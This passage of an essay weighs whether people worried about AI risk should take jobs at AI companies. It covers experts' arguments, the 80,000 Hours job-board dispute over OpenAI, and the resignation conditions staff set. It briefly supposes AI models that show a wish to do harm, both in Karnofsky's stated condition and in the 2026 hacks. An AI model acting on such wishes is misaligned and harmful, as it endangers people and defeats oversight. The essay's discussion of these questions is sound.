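One of the strictest experts compares AI companies to people pulling an asteroid towards Earth for profit. This expert would accept an AI job only at a company that keeps its research secret and doesn't advance the state of the art. Another rejects the common claim that safety researchers need more powerful models to study. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without advanced AI to study and 10 years with it, and somebody will cause a disaster five years after the technology is invented. Researchers can do only half the work in those five years, so they must do the other half beforehand, which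 takes ten years. Speeding up AI shortens that time.

One of the more permissive experts notes that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021, so one more person adds only 1/6,000 to the field, and thinks the good a worried researcher could do inside a company is likely to be much larger. But if a year of that person's work brings advanced AI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or 88 minutes, it adds about 3.3 units of risk on the earlier assumptions, which is more than a typical safety researcher removes in a year. Another permissive expert advises people to spend at least 95% of their time doing the job well and the rest acting as part of the company's conscience.

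The experts in between make finer distinctions. One would avoid work on the bottlenecks to advanced AI, such as making large models cheaper to train, but tells students not to worry about their projects. A second would approve of taking a capability job in order to lobby for safety if the job is very senior, but not if it is junior. That is awkward for anyone who plans to start at the bottom and work up. A third would accept capability work by someone who could, without deceiving anybody, make one leading company 1% less likely to think that another will betray it. (Few applicants could measure that, and the expert advises people who can't judge it to stay away.)

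A sample of eleven anonymous people can't show how common each view is. But even those who find capability jobs acceptable defend them by citing other benefits, such as skills or influence, which suggests that none of the eleven thinks speeding up AI is good in itself.

In a July 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) complained that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team and delivered far less. The company had also used non-criticism agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign. Raemon allowed that a few skilled people might do good there, but thought a public job board was the wrong way to find them.

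Conor Barnes, who ran the board, had also lost confidence in OpenAI. He replied that a listing wasn't an endorsement, and that the board now listed only OpenAI's security jobs and those directly concerned with safety. He argued that it is better to protect even a reckless company's models from theft. Raemon then asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI advertised capability work as "alignment", and guessed there was a 60% chance that one current listing did this. Barnes said he didn't expect the descriptions of OpenAI's safety teams to be outright lies, but would reconsider listing a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year.

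Barnes is right about security jobs, since stolen models would endanger people no matter who built them. Raemon has the stronger argument about endorsement. Another critic pointed out that the job board described its listings as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, and most readers would take that as a recommendation.

The charity 80,000 Hours's advice on working for AI companies has become more cautious since it first published its guide in June 2023. When it announced a revised version in August 2024, it said that events over the previous year had made it more concerned about such work (80,000 Hours and Arden Koehler, 2024). The revised guide's overall verdict is "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety, security and governance, but advises against most others, including sales and fundraising, unless the applicant feels "awesome" about the company as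 a force for good.

In July 2026, the charity 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board. The job board's manager had concluded from rapid progress in AI that AI work mattered far more (*Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). The charity announced no change to its rules for jobs at AI companies, so the 2024 advice appears to still apply.

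### Conditions for staying

People who defend working at AI companies usually attach conditions. 80,000 Hours tells employees to keep friends outside the company, speak up about serious problems and be ready to quit. Carlsmith said that being unable to write publicly as he wished would be a strong reason to leave, and that he would leave if he came to think joining had been a mistake.

Companies have broken some of the promises that staff may have relied on. OpenAI failed to deliver the promised computing power, and it dissolved its safety team after several senior members resigned in 2024. Those members did leave once the conditions for their work were gone. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, anyone who had joined because of that commitment lost that reason to stay. Carlsmith hadn't relied on it, and had written that he was wary of justifications that depend on Anthropic doing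 the right thing at great commercial cost.

Staff at the leading companies seem to have some freedom to speak. Hubinger publicly estimated the risk while working at Anthropic, and over a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July letter. But there is no public record of the people who stay quiet to protect their careers, so these examples can't show how free the average employee feels.

It is harder to tell whether anyone has kept a promise to leave, because defenders of staying rarely say what would make them go. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin that humanity is handling the arrival of advanced AI about as badly as possible, but he gives roughly even odds that things will go well anyway. He has also said that he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision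 would depend on what a pause could achieve. (He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in the company.)

The hacks of 2026 show how little such a condition may require. The models involved couldn't do unlimited harm, and people can argue about whether they showed any wish to. Coxon resigned that September, while others who shared many of his fears stayed. An employee could set a stricter test by writing down a specific event that would make her resign, such as the company training a new model over the objections of its outside evaluators, and giving a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI. She would also need enough savings to resign, and unvested shares will always give her a reason to delay.
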